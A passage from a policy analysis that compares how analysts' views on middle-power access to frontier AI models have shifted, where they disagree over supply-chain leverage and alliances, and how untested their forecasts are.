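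Leicht's essays show how quickly events can upset a strategy. *Import Imperatives* described a cut-off as a nuclear option that would destroy the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. A few months later, the US government cut off foreign users over a domestic security concern. Leicht had also called building a frontier model a core mistake, but in *The Moonshot* he wrote that sceptics, himself included, had dismissed the idea too readily, and that it was the only sound choice if frontier AI was decisive and America unreliable.

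He still preferred access deals and mutual dependence, as he had in *Cut Off*, and did not recommend the project as the practical course, but he had changed his view of how much security those deals and that dependence could provide. He also became more critical of models that trail the frontier. In the spring he wanted allies to have one as a fallback. By June he thought such a model would be inadequate if the United States restricted access to frontier models and hardly necessary if it did not, although he still favoured supporting one if it cost little.

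His advice on what to trade changed too. ASPI's podcast notice *New Stop the World episode*, published by August, summarises his view that building data centres in Australia would guarantee future access to American models. By October, according to Caffarra, the case for leverage relied more on industry and included an admission that hosting foreign data centres was "not a geopolitical strategy." That would be a significant retreat from *Cut Off*, where data centres were the main thing allies had to offer.

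### Where the authors disagree

Almost none of these analysts think a single middle power can match the United States or China, and most want states to use several suppliers. They disagree about how much a state loses by using slightly weaker AI. Leicht fears that small differences will decide economic and military competition. Caffarra thinks the need for the latest American models has been exaggerated, and Brookings would accept weaker models in areas where control matters more. Measurements of how far a model lags cannot settle this, because they don't cover how much the delay harms a hospital or an army.

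Analysts also disagree on whether to use supply chains as a threat. Carnegie wants middle powers to acquire positions that would deter a cut-off, and Leicht would openly threaten to withhold chip equipment to protect a joint project. Brookings says governments should not use Europe's, Japan's and South Korea's positions to apply pressure, because this would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. It prefers both sides to recognise their mutual dependence and show restraint. But if nobody is willing to use that dependence, it may not deter a government that acts as quickly as Washington did in June.

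The last major dispute is over independent alliances. Brookings describes an American draft letter, reported by Reuters in August, which said that Pax Silica membership was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The letter did not name China, so it could also apply to a middle-power coalition. Chatham House treats alignment as one option and cooperation among middle powers as another. If Washington enforced such a condition, choosing one could rule out the other.

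### Untested forecasts

Scenario work can show what a strategy depends on and which choices would be useful in several futures, but it cannot establish which future is likely. Carnegie's claim about chokepoints is a judgement about four hypothetical scenarios, and no state has yet used a chokepoint to keep its access to a frontier model. Leicht's $500 billion figure is one analyst's estimate for an untried project.

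In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five large European computing sites to have more than 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027. But the European Commission did not open the tender until July 2026, and Brookings now expects the first sites to start operating around mid-2028. Even on the original schedule, the five sites together would have had about 500,000 chips. If the chips were comparable, that would be a sixth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project needs.

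Agreement between analysts is also weaker evidence than it looks. Leicht and Winter-Levy both work at Carnegie and co-authored a report for the Foundation for American Innovation on how the United States could export AI to its allies. Many of the proposals also respond to the same few events, particularly the limited release of Mythos and the June order. There has not been a second cut-off, so no country has yet shown that following the analysts' advice preserves access.
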